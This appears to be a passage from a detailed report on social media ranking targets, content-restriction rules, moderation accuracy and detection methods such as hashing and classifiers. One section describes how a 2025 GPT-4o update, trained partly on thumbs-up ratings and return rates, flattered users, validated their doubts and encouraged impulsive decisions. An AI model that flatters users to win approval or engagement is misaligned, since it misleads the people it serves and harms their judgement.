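Retention is difficult to use for ranking because it depends on the whole feed and can't be measured for a single post. A platform can use it to choose between sets of ranking weights by testing each set on a random group of users for several months and keeping the one with the most returning users. It can also look for early behaviour that predicts retention and rank by that, but the early behaviour then becomes the real target.

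Long experiments need many users. A platform needs about 60,000 in each group to reliably detect a fall in retention from 90% to 89.5%. Staff may also not want to wait for results. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that companies often tie employees' performance measures to engagement, so a team that gives up clicks this quarter to improve retention next year may seem to have failed.

Retention can also mislead. People may return out of compulsion, or because all their friends use the same app. A platform can raise retention with streaks and notifications without making the feed better.

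### How thumbs-up ratings failed for GPT-4o

Explicit approval can go wrong as a target, as OpenAI found with ChatGPT in April 2025, even though it looks safer than clicks because pressing a thumbs-up button is a deliberate judgement. ChatGPT doesn't rank posts, but OpenAI trains it in a comparable way, by scoring its replies with a weighted set of reward signals and making high-scoring replies more likely.

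An update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the ratings and several other changes each looked beneficial alone, but together probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. ChatGPT's memory of users may also have contributed. The case therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

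OpenAI's tests before release are just as relevant to a feed designer. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, its term for this excessive eagerness to please, and it followed the ratings rather than the testers' judgment. It has since promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

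A person rating a chatbot's reply knows whether they liked it, but not whether its advice will turn out well. A survey question shown right after a post has the same limitation. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

Later reporting weakens the case for that remedy. The Decoder, relaying a New York Times investigation, reports that return rates had become ChatGPT's key success measure and that the flattering version won its A/B test because users came back more often. If so, retention would have favoured the same mistake as the ratings, at least over the length of that test. GPT-5, the next major model, cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6%, according to VentureBeat, and many users found the change in manner jarring. Their complaints are hard to interpret because they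 may have missed flattery that did them no good or warmth they had good reason to value.

### Assessing the posts themselves

A platform can also have reviewers or software judge a post's quality without using viewers' reactions. A language model might estimate how well a post supports its claims or how hostile it is to political opponents, and the platform can add that estimate to the post's ranking score with a positive or negative weight. Platforms also demote posts that nearly break the rules, but these quality estimates are meant to rank posts that are clearly allowed.

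*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports an experiment on X in which software moved posts expressing hostility to the other party up or down in users' feeds. Moving them down reduced users' dislike of the other party, and moving them up increased it.

Reports differ on whether cleaner feeds reduce engagement. The 2024 preprint found no significant change, while The Decoder, describing a similar experiment on X, reports that people with cleaner feeds spent slightly less time there and liked fewer posts. The second result is consistent with the browser-extension experiment described earlier, in which hiding toxic posts reduced Facebook use, so a company should plan for a small drop in engagement.

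The larger difficulty is defining quality. A classifier trained on one group's idea of civility may penalise another group's ordinary speech, and a skilled propagandist can write a hostile post in polite language.

### Limiting very active accounts

A few accounts produce a disproportionate share of toxic posts, so a platform can also act on how often an account posts. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, 2026, Nature) tested a feed that did this on Bluesky, a network similar to X. Bluesky lets outsiders write feeds for its users, so the study didn't need any company's cooperation.

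For eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election, 2,000 active users who identified as Democrats or Republicans each received one of three feeds at random. One ranked posts by predicted engagement and another showed the newest first. The third, called "diversified extremity", also used predicted engagement but adjusted the scores of political and social posts:

adjustment = α × P(toxic) + β × P(constructive) + γ × (super-poster)

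A classifier estimated the probability that each post was toxic and the probability that it was constructive. The feed ranked constructive posts higher, and toxic posts and posts from super-posters lower. Super-posters were accounts that posted more than five times in 24 hours, roughly the most active 1%, and the count restarted each day. In a pilot that did not adjust for super-posters, the changes in ranking were mild. A purely toxic post with 1,000 likes ranked as if it had about 785, and a purely constructive one as if it had about 1,150.

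The engagement feed showed more moralised, emotional and toxic political posts than the chronological feed. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the largest increases, in moral outrage and political posts, were about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57.3% increase after the election for political posts alone. The diversified feed showed less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, but the chronological feed came closest to the actual mix of posts on Bluesky.

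The diversified feed's formula directly penalises toxic posts as well as limiting super-posters, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from limiting super-posters. Kellogg Insight leaves out this penalty when it describes the feed as just turning down the loudest accounts, without any decision about content.

The effects on perceived norms were mixed. People with the engagement feed thought their network disliked the other party more. They also underestimated how tolerant others were of toxic posts, perhaps because they saw so many people objecting to such posts. Their estimates were about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale than those of people with the chronological feed. The diversified feed largely removed this difference, but it did not make people significantly better than engagement-feed users at estimating how common political, toxic or emotional posts were.

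After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. Both groups logged in about as often, but the study required them to log in twice a day, so this is weak evidence that a platform could adopt the feed without losing users. Brady and colleagues found few significant differences in what users liked, shared or posted. But people engaged with such posts so rarely that, for most types, the data rule out only very large changes, such as a fall of more than 50% to 70% or a doubling. Bluesky's users also lean left, and two months is a short time for habits to change.

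The diversified feed contained slightly less constructive material than the engagement feed, although its formula rewarded such posts. Brady and colleagues told the journal's reviewers that about 10% of posts classified as constructive also expressed moral outrage, which the engagement feed promoted, and that some super-posters wrote thoughtful political threads. The diversified feed would also demote a reporter who posted often about a flood. Posting counts are very easy to collect, but an operator can evade a limit of five posts per account by opening more accounts.

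### Approval across opposed groups

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on both sides of a divide approve of. The platform collects upvotes, estimates which side each voter is on and combines the two sides' approval rates so that a low rate on either side lowers the post's score. One way is to multiply the rates. If 80% of liberals and 10% of conservatives approve of a post, its average approval is 45% but its bridging score is only 0.08. A post that 40% of each group approves of has a lower average but a bridging score of 0.16, so it ranks higher.

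*Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) describes a test that compared bridging with random order, ranking by total engagement and ranking by approval from the reader's own side. Nearly 500 people first reacted to short argumentative posts on political and social topics. About 1,000 others then stated their beliefs before and after seeing a feed made from those posts. The University of Copenhagen summarises the result in the title *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*. However, each feed contained only three posts, and the study couldn't show whether people would keep using a bridging feed or whether their new beliefs would last.

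The method needs votes from both sides on the same post, which new posts and niche topics may never get. The platform must also infer users' politics, and a campaign can exploit this by running accounts that pose as opponents and upvote its posts. Two opposed groups can also both upvote a post that is false or that expresses contempt for a third group.

### Values chosen by the user

In the methods described so far, the platform chooses the target. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, developed and tested in 2025, that lets users choose it. The method uses a list of 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure.

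A language model, GPT-4o, scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value, giving a 0 if the post contradicts the value or doesn't express it. The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1. The software multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results and sorts the posts by the total.

For example, if a user sets the weights for caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and power to −1, a post congratulating a colleague on a volunteering award that scores 4 for caring and 5 for achievement gets a weighted total of 6.5. A boast about crushing a business rival that scores 6 for achievement and 4 for power gets −1, so it appears lower in the feed.

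To check GPT-4o's scores, the researchers compared them with human ratings of 4,562 posts. Its scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, compared with 1.07 for an individual rater. They then ran two experiments with posts from participants' own X feeds. In the first, 141 people saw the normal feed beside one ranked by a single value they held strongly, and they identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In the second, 250 people set the weights with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one.

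Among 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the order of posts their settings produced had almost no correlation with X's own order (0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). X's feed gave the most prominence to pleasure and novelty, while the users' settings gave the biggest boost to posts about the welfare of others.

But recognising a feed does not mean being better off with it, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did not test whether people were happier or kept their settings. X's engagement ranking had already selected every candidate post, so the sliders could only reorder what X had chosen. A platform would have to pay for a language model to score every post on 19 values, and people could add caring phrases to their posts to raise their scores. Users may also choose values they admire and later miss the gossip.

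### Comparing the targets

| Target | Data needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted engagement | Existing logs, grouped by action and relationship | Publishers provoke whichever action earns most |
| Predicted survey answers | Answers about randomly chosen views | Non-response and sparse data distort the predictions |
| "Show me less" | Button presses | Few people use it, and groups can target opponents |
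| Long-term retention | Months of return visits by large random groups | Habit or flattery looks like satisfaction |
| Thumbs-up ratings | Ratings straight after use | People reward what pleases them at the time |
| Assessed quality | A written standard and a tested classifier | Polite hostility passes and blunt speech suffers |
| Limits on active accounts | Posting counts | Useful frequent posters lose reach, and others open more accounts |
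| Approval across groups | Votes and an estimate of each voter's side | Fake opponents vote, or both sides agree on a falsehood |
| Values chosen by the user | User settings and value scores for each post | Users choose ideals they don't want to read about |

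## Deciding which posts to restrict and by what means

Whatever ranking target a platform chooses, it must also decide which posts to keep off the feed, which to show only to adults and which to cover with a warning. It needs written rules so that thousands of reviewers and a filter treat the same post the same way.

### From a worry to a rule

"Content that harms teenagers" is too vague to serve as a rule. One reviewer might apply it to diet advice and another to horror films, and neither can tell from a post whether it will harm anyone. Facebook's early instructions were similarly vague. Dave Willner, its first head of content policy, recalled in Vice's *The Impossible Job* that moderators once worked from a single page and were instructed to take down anything that made them uncomfortable. When the company had pairs of moderators judge the same posts independently, they often disagreed.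 Facebook then moved to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about what a post contains. By November 2018, its guidelines on glorifying violence listed 18 specific types of content, such as visible internal organs, according to a note by Mark Zuckerberg that Facebook (2020) later sent to Dutch officials.

To write such a rule, a platform picks one harm, describes what a reviewer can see in posts that cause it, lists the exceptions and assigns an action to each case. Meta's *Suicide, Self-Injury, and Eating Disorders* does this for one part of the worry about teenagers. Meta wants to stop posts that promote eating disorders but let people talk about their own. These are some of the cases:

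| What the post contains | Meta's action |
|---|---|
| Encouragement of an eating disorder, or instructions for one | Removal |
| Instructions for extreme weight loss | Removal |
| A focus on ribs, thigh gaps, hollow cheeks or similar features, with terms associated with eating disorders | Removal |
| A focus on the same features in a recovery context | Warning screen, adults only |
| The author's admission of an eating disorder | Adults only, with links to help |
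| The author's admission of extreme weight-loss behaviour, without eating-disorder terms | Adults only |

A photograph of someone's ribs with the caption "two years into anorexia recovery" fits both the third row and the fourth, since the caption contains an eating-disorder term. Reviewers therefore have to check first whether a post is about recovery, and they need a definition of recovery to do so. Meta's internal guidelines require a clear statement that the user has healed or is healing, according to the Oversight Board's *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts* (2025). Meta set up the Board to review its decisions about individual posts.

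That decision concerned two posts that Meta had wrongly removed. In one, a mental health professional shared a series of images about how to talk to people who look underweight. The third image advised against guessing someone's clothing size or remarking that they were wasting away. Meta's software flagged it, and a reviewer who could see only that image decided it encouraged eating disorders. Meta removed the image and barred the author from live video and advertising for 30 days. On appeal, one reviewer found nothing wrong, a second couldn't get the images to load, and Meta kept the removal in place until the Board took up the case. The Board considered the image clearly harmless even on its own, so the missing context doesn't fully explain the mistake.

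The Oversight Board's *Fruit juice diet* (2023) concerned two Facebook videos of an interview with a woman who had consumed only fruit juice for months. In the second, she looked extremely thin and encouraged the interviewer to try the diet. Together the videos drew more than two million views. At the time, Meta removed instructions for drastic weight loss only if they came with terms associated with eating disorders, because it didn't want to remove people's accounts of their own bodies and health. The videos contained no such terms, so the Board agreed that they could stay up, although it thought the diet could be dangerous.

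Meta has since dropped that condition for instructions on extreme weight loss. The new rule can cover dangerous advice that avoids the familiar terms, but reviewers now have to judge what counts as extreme without a keyword to look for. Guy Rosen, then a Facebook vice president, told Vice that each added exception or nuance may make a rule fairer in unusual cases but also cause more errors.

### Checking whether reviewers agree

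The usual check is to have two reviewers judge the same posts independently. Suppose they look at 1,000 posts. Both call 30 of them violating and both allow 930, while each marks 20 posts that the other allows. They agree on 96% of the posts, which sounds excellent, but mostly reflects how few posts either of them marked. Each marked 5%, so two people marking 5% at random would agree on 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5%. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

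κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) = (0.96 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Both reviewers marked only 30 of the 70 posts that at least one of them marked. The people who write the rule should read the other 40 and look for what the reviewers disagreed about. If many of the 40 show athletes with visible ribs, the definition needs a sentence about sport. They should then test the new wording on new posts.

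Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong, for instance if neither reads the caption. To measure accuracy, the platform has to compare reviewers' decisions with careful judgements by people who know the rule well. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that for some types of content Facebook's review teams made the wrong decision in more than 10% of cases, whereas Vice had reported a target error rate of under 1%. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) says that outside experts found the company's accuracy audits well designed, provided that staff carried them out as described.

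The Oversight Board has repeatedly asked Meta to assess reviewers' accuracy regularly. Meta replied that it already tracks how many posts it takes down and restores. The Board objected that these figures don't measure accuracy. They omit mistakes that nobody contested. Facebook has also told the Board that reviewers' answers help train the filter, so reviewers' errors affect its training too.

### The available actions

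Once a platform has defined a type of post, it can choose among several restrictions. They differ in how much harm they prevent and how much a mistake causes.

| Action | Effect | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking at upload | Nobody sees the post | The author can't publish, and no reader can point out the error |
| Removal | Views stop, but some people may have seen the post | The author loses the post and sometimes account features |
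| Demotion | Fewer people see the post | The author loses readers and may never learn why |
| Warning screen | Viewers choose whether to look | People skip a harmless or useful post |
| Notice with context, which platforms call a label | People see the post along with a correction or source | A wrong notice discredits a true post |
| Age limit | Only adults see the post | Teenagers lose information they may need |
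| Exclusion from recommendations | Followers see the post but strangers don't | New and small accounts can't find an audience |

Blocking at upload makes sense if software can recognise the material reliably and nobody has a good reason to share it, as with copies of known child abuse images. It also suits posts that can be delayed. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under the EU's code on disinformation, says the company holds every advertisement for 24 hours while software and staff review it. Few users would accept the same delay for a message to friends.

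Milder actions do less damage when a platform misjudges a harmless post, but they leave more harm in place when the post is harmful. A warning screen does little for the target of a threat, and an age limit fails if a 14-year-old has registered as 20. Demotion is useful for material that the platform dislikes but doesn't want to ban. For example, under *Unsafe Reporting About Suicide*, Meta demotes news articles that describe suicide in a celebratory way.

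One restriction can also trigger another. The Oversight Board notes that when Meta puts a warning screen on a post, it also stops recommending the post to people who don't follow the author. In an earlier case, the Board found it excessive to stop recommending awareness-raising posts that only adults could see. Anyone who audits a "mild" restriction should therefore check how many views the post loses.

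A platform can also stop paying for a type of post. Meta shared advertising revenue with the page that published the fruit-juice videos, and a majority of the Board wanted Meta to end such payments for extreme diet content. Some members worried that this would discourage people from discussing diets at all. Others wanted an age limit as well, and perhaps a notice about the health risks.

### Posts just inside the line

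In his 2018 note, Zuckerberg claimed that wherever Facebook draws the line between allowed and banned posts, people on average engage more with posts closer to it, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like them. He wrote that this held for almost every category, including revealing photographs just short of nudity and offensive posts just short of hate speech. His remedy was to demote "borderline" posts more heavily the closer they came to the line.

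He offered little evidence. His note refers to Facebook's own research and includes a graph, but gives no sample sizes, no measure of how close posts came to breaking a rule and no data that outsiders could check. Independent work supports part of the claim. In the transcription experiment described earlier, toxic wording led more people to open the comments, and another study found that Twitter's engagement ranking favoured angry tweets. But neither study measured how close the posts came to breaking a rule.

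A stricter rule wouldn't remove publishers' incentive to go as far as the rules allow. Suppose a publisher can make a mild, a provocative or a borderline version of a video, and each would reach 10,000 people. If 2% of viewers engage with the mild version, 4% with the provocative one and 8% with the borderline one, the publisher gets 200, 400 or 800 engagements and has good reason to choose the borderline version. If the platform bans that version, the provocative one becomes the closest to the line and gets the most engagement of the two still allowed. The ban may still be worthwhile because it removes the worst posts.

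Demotion removes the incentive only if views fall faster than engagement per view rises. If the platform cuts the provocative version to 4,000 viewers and the borderline one to 1,000, they earn 160 and 80 engagements, fewer than the mild version's 200. If the platform only halved the borderline version's audience, that version would earn 400, twice as many as the mild one.

Demotion harms people who have broken no rule. A photographer whose nudes stay within the guidelines may lose most of their audience with no explanation and no decision to appeal. Zuckerberg proposed letting users turn the demotion off for their own feeds, which would help those who want to see such work. The argument that demotion changes authors' incentives also holds only if authors notice that they are losing views and work out why.

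### Allowed posts that may harm some viewers

Some posts that are harmless to most people can be bad for a teenager who already dislikes their body. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (October 2025) revealed an internal Meta study of such posts, which Instagram didn't ban. The study covered prominent display of chests, buttocks or thighs, explicit judgements about body types, and material about disordered eating or negative body image.

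Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More 'Eating Disorder Adjacent' Content to Vulnerable Teens* describes a study in which Meta asked 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–2024 school year how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Researchers then sampled by hand the posts these teenagers had seen over three months. For the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies, eating-disorder-adjacent posts made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. A broader group of posts, which included risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering, made up 27% of what the vulnerable teenagers saw and 13.6% of what the others saw.

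The study can't show that the posts made anyone feel worse because, as Meta's researchers pointed out, teenagers who already felt bad might have looked for them. Jenny Radesky, a professor of pediatrics who reviewed the study for Reuters, thought the findings supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. An engagement-ranked feed could well do this, but the study didn't separate the feed's choices from the teenagers' own. A platform could separate them by showing fewer of these posts to a random group of teenagers and comparing how that group and the others felt some months later.

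Meta's existing tools missed 98.5% of the "sensitive" content that it thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. Meta had designed those tools to find posts that broke its rules, so the figure doesn't mean their recall was 1.5%. The researchers were not especially surprised, since the company had only recently started to build an algorithm for sensitive content. But an auditor who checked only the prevalence of rule-breaking posts would have overlooked nearly all of this exposure.

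Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences. He pointed to its plan to apply PG-13 film standards to what minors see, and said that since July 2025 it had halved the amount of age-restricted content shown to teenagers on Instagram. It isn't clear how much of the eating-disorder-adjacent material counts as age-restricted.

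One fitness photograph is unlikely to hurt anyone, but hundreds in a month might. Capping the share of such posts in every teenager's feed may therefore be a better remedy than restricting individual posts. The platform also would not have to identify vulnerable teenagers by inferring their mental health from their behaviour.

### Misleading posts

Reviewers can usually recognize nudity in a photograph, but they often can't tell from a post alone whether its claim is false. "The polling station on Mill Street closes at six" may be true in one town and false in the next, and a genuine picture of a flood becomes misleading if its caption gives the wrong year. To judge such posts, a platform needs outside information, which it can get from professional fact-checkers or its own users.

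In the EU, Meta relies on independent fact-checking organisations to rate posts "false", "altered", "partly false" or "missing context". Before rating a post, they may call sources, consult public data or authenticate images. Meta demotes posts rated false or altered. In the United States, Zuckerberg announced in January 2025 that users' notes would replace the fact-checkers, as Hendrix reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* (2025).

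The users' notes follow the model of Community Notes on X. Contributors write short notes that add context to a post, and others rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system is a form of the bridging described earlier. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, set out the core model, in which the predicted rating of note n by user u is:

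r = μ + hᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × gₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings and hᵤ is the user's general generosity. The product fᵤ × gₙ measures how well the note fits the user's viewpoint. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness across viewpoints, and X shows the note publicly if iₙ is at least 0.4.

Suppose μ + hᵤ is 0.2 for everyone. A partisan note has iₙ = 0.3, and its viewpoint term is +0.4 for users on the right and −0.4 for users on the left, so users on the right give it 0.9 and users on the left give it 0.1. A neutral note has iₙ = 0.5 and gets 0.7 from both sides. If nine raters in ten are on the right, the partisan note has the higher average, 0.82 against 0.7, but X shows only the neutral one.

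Both methods are slow compared with the spread of a popular post. Fact-checkers need time to investigate, and a note appears only after enough people have rated it. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which posts received about 50% fewer reposts if a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it appeared after about 48 hours. In a crisis, neither method may be fast enough. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta detect dangerous misinformation in crises without depending on signals from outside partners. In May 2026, Meta classed this as work it already does, according to its *Oversight Board recommendations*.

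Professional fact-checkers can examine only a small number of claims, but Meta uses software to find identical and nearly identical copies of the posts they rate. A single rating, whether correct or mistaken, can therefore apply to many posts. Community Notes has many more potential contributors, but most of their notes stayed hidden during the period Alimohammadi and colleagues studied because too few people with different viewpoints found them helpful.

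In fact-checking, a small group of professionals chooses which claims to examine, and readers who distrust them have no say. Some studies have found that people trust widely endorsed notes more than a platform's own misinformation labels. But the contributors to these notes are partisan, and are more likely to challenge posts from the other side and to rate notes from their own side as helpful.

A rule that X introduced in September 2022 may have added another bias. X began scoring contributors on whether their ratings matched each note's eventual status, and new contributors needed a minimum score before they could write notes. This gave anyone who wanted to write notes a reason to rate the way they expected the majority to. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared notes from before and after the change. The share eventually rated helpful rose from 6.1% to 12.6% on controversial topics such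 as politics and public health, and from 6.2% to 19.9% on other topics. In a comparison of the 12 weeks before the change with the 12 weeks after, the rise was about 9 percentage points smaller for controversial topics (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 16 points).

Controversial notes therefore became more likely to succeed, but fell behind other notes. The platform had also relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time. This change helps to explain why both shares rose, and it may have favoured uncontroversial notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues call the comparison descriptive and don't claim that it identifies the cause.

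They do report other signs of conformity. Among 1,202 users active both before and after the change, the correlation between how well a note fitted a user's viewpoint and how the user rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Users may have been following the majority they expected, or they may have started to judge notes more fairly. The researchers propose giving more weight to contributors whose ratings are consistent, even if they often disagree with the majority. This weighting reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28%, though better predictions of ratings don't guarantee more accurate notes.

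### How removal affects later behaviour

Removing a comment stops people from seeing it, and it may also change what the author writes next. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) studied this in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, using 412 million public comments that adults in the United States posted on Facebook between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. If the score was above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment unless people chose to show all comments. If it was above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment and warned the author.

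Comments just above and just below a threshold are almost alike, so the researchers could treat the difference in Facebook's response as nearly random. User reports and other systems also affected the response, so the threshold didn't decide every case. The researchers' method, a fuzzy regression discontinuity design, corrects for this by dividing the jump in later behaviour at the threshold by the jump in the chance of deletion. For example, if that chance rises by 50 percentage points and commenters later commit 0.06 fewer violations on average, the estimated effect of a deletion is 0.06/0.5, or 0.12 fewer violations.

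For people with no recent violations, deletion led to 0.12 fewer comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next seven days, about half the average of 0.23 among similar people just below the threshold. They also posted 4.6 fewer comments, compared with an average of 13. Over 28 days, deletion still reduced violations, by 0.19, but no longer clearly affected how much people commented, so they seem to have kept commenting while breaking the rules less often.

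Deletion also affected other people in the conversation. In threads with 20 or fewer comments at the time of the deletion, Facebook later hid or deleted about 0.9 fewer comments by other participants. Longer threads showed no clear effect, perhaps because fewer people see any single comment there.

The study counted only the rule-breaking that Facebook's own systems detected. If some users learned to phrase threats in ways that the classifier missed, they would appear to have reformed. Reviewers could check this by labelling a random sample of later comments by users in the study. The results also cover only comments near the threshold, where the rule is hardest to apply, so they are little evidence of how people respond when Facebook deletes an explicit threat.

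Hiding a comment had no significant effect on what its author or anyone else did later, though Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that a different threshold might have produced one. Hiding still reduces the number of people who see the comment, but the result casts some doubt on Zuckerberg's hope that reduced distribution will discourage provocative posts. Professional publishers, who watch their audience figures closely, may respond to demotion, while an ordinary commenter may not notice it.

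## Detecting harmful and misleading posts before they spread

Once a platform has written its rules, it has to find the posts that break them. Software does most of this work, and how long it can spend on each post depends on when it checks.

### When to check a post

A platform can check a post before publishing it, before recommending it to strangers, or when its audience starts to grow.

Authors expect a comment or photograph to appear within a second or two, so only very fast checks are practical before publication. Checks on videos can take a little longer because the platform has to convert the file anyway. Checks made before the platform recommends a post to strangers can take minutes or hours, because the author's followers can already see the post and few authors will notice that it hasn't been recommended yet.

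The third kind of check begins when a post passes a set number of views, or gains views much faster than the account's posts usually do. Few posts reach a large audience, so the platform can take the time to review each of them carefully. But a post keeps spreading while it waits for a decision. A post that triggers a review at 1,000 views and doubles its views every half hour will have 16,000 after a two-hour wait. The platform could stop recommending posts during the wait, but then fewer people would see a genuine news report when it is most useful. This check also misses threats that only their target reads.

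### Matching copies of known material

Hash matching is fast enough to run before publication. It compares each upload with files that reviewers have already judged. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. With an ordinary cryptographic hash, changing one pixel changes the whole code, so it finds only exact copies. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, or fingerprints, which change only a little when the picture changes a little. A toy version for photographs works like this:

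1. **Fingerprint.** Software shrinks the banned picture to eight squares with brightness values of 200, 180, 90, 60, 210, 170, 80 and 50. It writes 1 for each square brighter than the median, which is 130, and 0 for the others. The fingerprint is 11001100.
2. **Distance.** Somebody uploads a copy with a white caption over the last square, which raises its brightness to 255 and the median to 175. The copy's fingerprint is 11001001. It differs from the original in two places, so the distance is 2.
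3. **Match limit.** The platform treats two pictures as the same if their distance is no more than a chosen limit. A limit of 2 catches this copy and a limit of 1 misses it.
4. **Action.** A match triggers whatever the platform has assigned to the banned picture, such as blocking the upload or sending it to a reviewer.

Making the whole picture slightly brighter would not change the fingerprint, because every square would stay on the same side of the median. But eight digits are far too few to tell pictures apart reliably. Only 70 such fingerprints have four ones and four zeros, and 17 of them, including the original, differ from the original in at most two digits. If all 70 were equally common, the toy version would match about a quarter of unrelated pictures. PDQ, which Facebook released in 2019 for anyone to use, produces 256 digits from the broad patterns of light and dark in a picture.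 Unrelated pictures typically differ in about 128 of them, far more than the usual match limit of about 31.

Companies can share fingerprints without sharing the pictures. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American non-profit, supplies fingerprints of child abuse images, and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism runs a database for terrorist material. StopNCII lets adults fingerprint their own intimate pictures on their own devices, so that participating platforms can block copies without receiving the originals. Sharing also spreads mistakes. If a company adds a harmless picture to a database, as Meta once did with a cartoon about the Colombian police, the software will remove copies of it.

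Hash matching can't detect anything new, because someone has to find and review a picture before its fingerprint can enter a database. A newly generated image has no match, and a mirrored or heavily cropped copy may differ too much from the original to match. Many offences also involve no file to match. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta sent the National Center more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation. Over 2 million concerned photos and videos, but more than 660,000 concerned inappropriate interactions with children, such as adults soliciting them.

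A platform can detect misleading posts by looking for text close in meaning to claims that fact-checkers have already rated false. Software represents the text as lists of numbers, as X does when it searches for posts to recommend, and compares the lists. This catches reworded versions of a claim, but a post that repeats the claim to correct it may be just as close.

### Trained classifiers

To find new material, platforms train classifiers on posts that people have labelled as violating or harmless. A classifier starts with arbitrary weights, predicts a label for each example and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Once trained, it scores every new post.

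The score can draw on much more than the words:

- **Text:** threats, slurs, sales language or a link to a suspicious address.
- **Image:** nudity, weapons, logos or writing inside the picture.
- **Account:** its age, its past violations or a sudden change of location.
- **Sharing pattern:** many accounts posting the same link within minutes, or one account posting hundreds of times an hour.

Software can detect harmful activity by combining signals that reveal little individually. In an example from Meta (2026), someone logged in to an account from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. A human reviewer would probably see nothing wrong with any one of these changes, but Meta's software identified the combination as a takeover. Another system detected a fake sporting goods shop from its use of a real logo, unusually low prices and odd web address.

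A classifier's score can be read as a probability only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of posts with a score of 0.8 break the platform's rules. Classifiers are often miscalibrated because violating posts are much more common in their training data than on the platform. Suppose half of the training examples are violating and a post scores 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 1% of posts on the platform are violating, the odds fall to 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%. The classifier may still rank posts in the right order, but the platform has to use a labelled random sample to convert the scores into probabilities.

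Training data contain so many violating posts because a random sample would contain hardly any. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI dealt with this when it built a classifier for the inputs and outputs of its language models. Only 0.04% of the sampled user prompts involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats. At those rates, 10,000 random prompts would yield about four examples involving self-harm and two containing hateful threats.

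OpenAI's solution was active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next. From a large random pool, the software selected some prompts at random, some with high scores for a category, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. People labelled them, OpenAI trained a new version, and the cycle repeated. This produced up to 22 times as many examples of rare violations and improved performance on rare categories up to tenfold. However, two of the three selections depend on the current classifier's scores, so if it scores a new kind of violation near zero, examples can enter the training data only through the random selection.

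OpenAI also used GPT-3, an early language model, to write examples of the rarest categories. Using a template, the company might request a teenager's forum post about a friend's self-harm, with some spelling errors and without the term "self-harm". Such examples helped at the start, when the company had few real ones. Later, Markov and colleagues found that adding a lot of generated text without checking its labels made the classifier worse. Public collections of labelled posts had similar drawbacks because they differed from OpenAI's own traffic in length and style and defined their labels differently.

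Classifiers can also learn false patterns from correctly labeled examples. An early version of OpenAI's classifier rated the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence, presumably because such phrases appeared often in hateful examples. The researchers wrote sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket, so that neither the insult nor the name of a group was enough on its own to make a sentence hateful. Adding 69,000 such examples raised a combined measure of precision and recall for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect.

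### Language models that read the rules

A classifier learns a rule only through examples. An operator can instead give a large language model the written rule along with the post, and the model can return a verdict with a reason. The operator can also include the caption, the comment being answered, and instructions for difficult cases.

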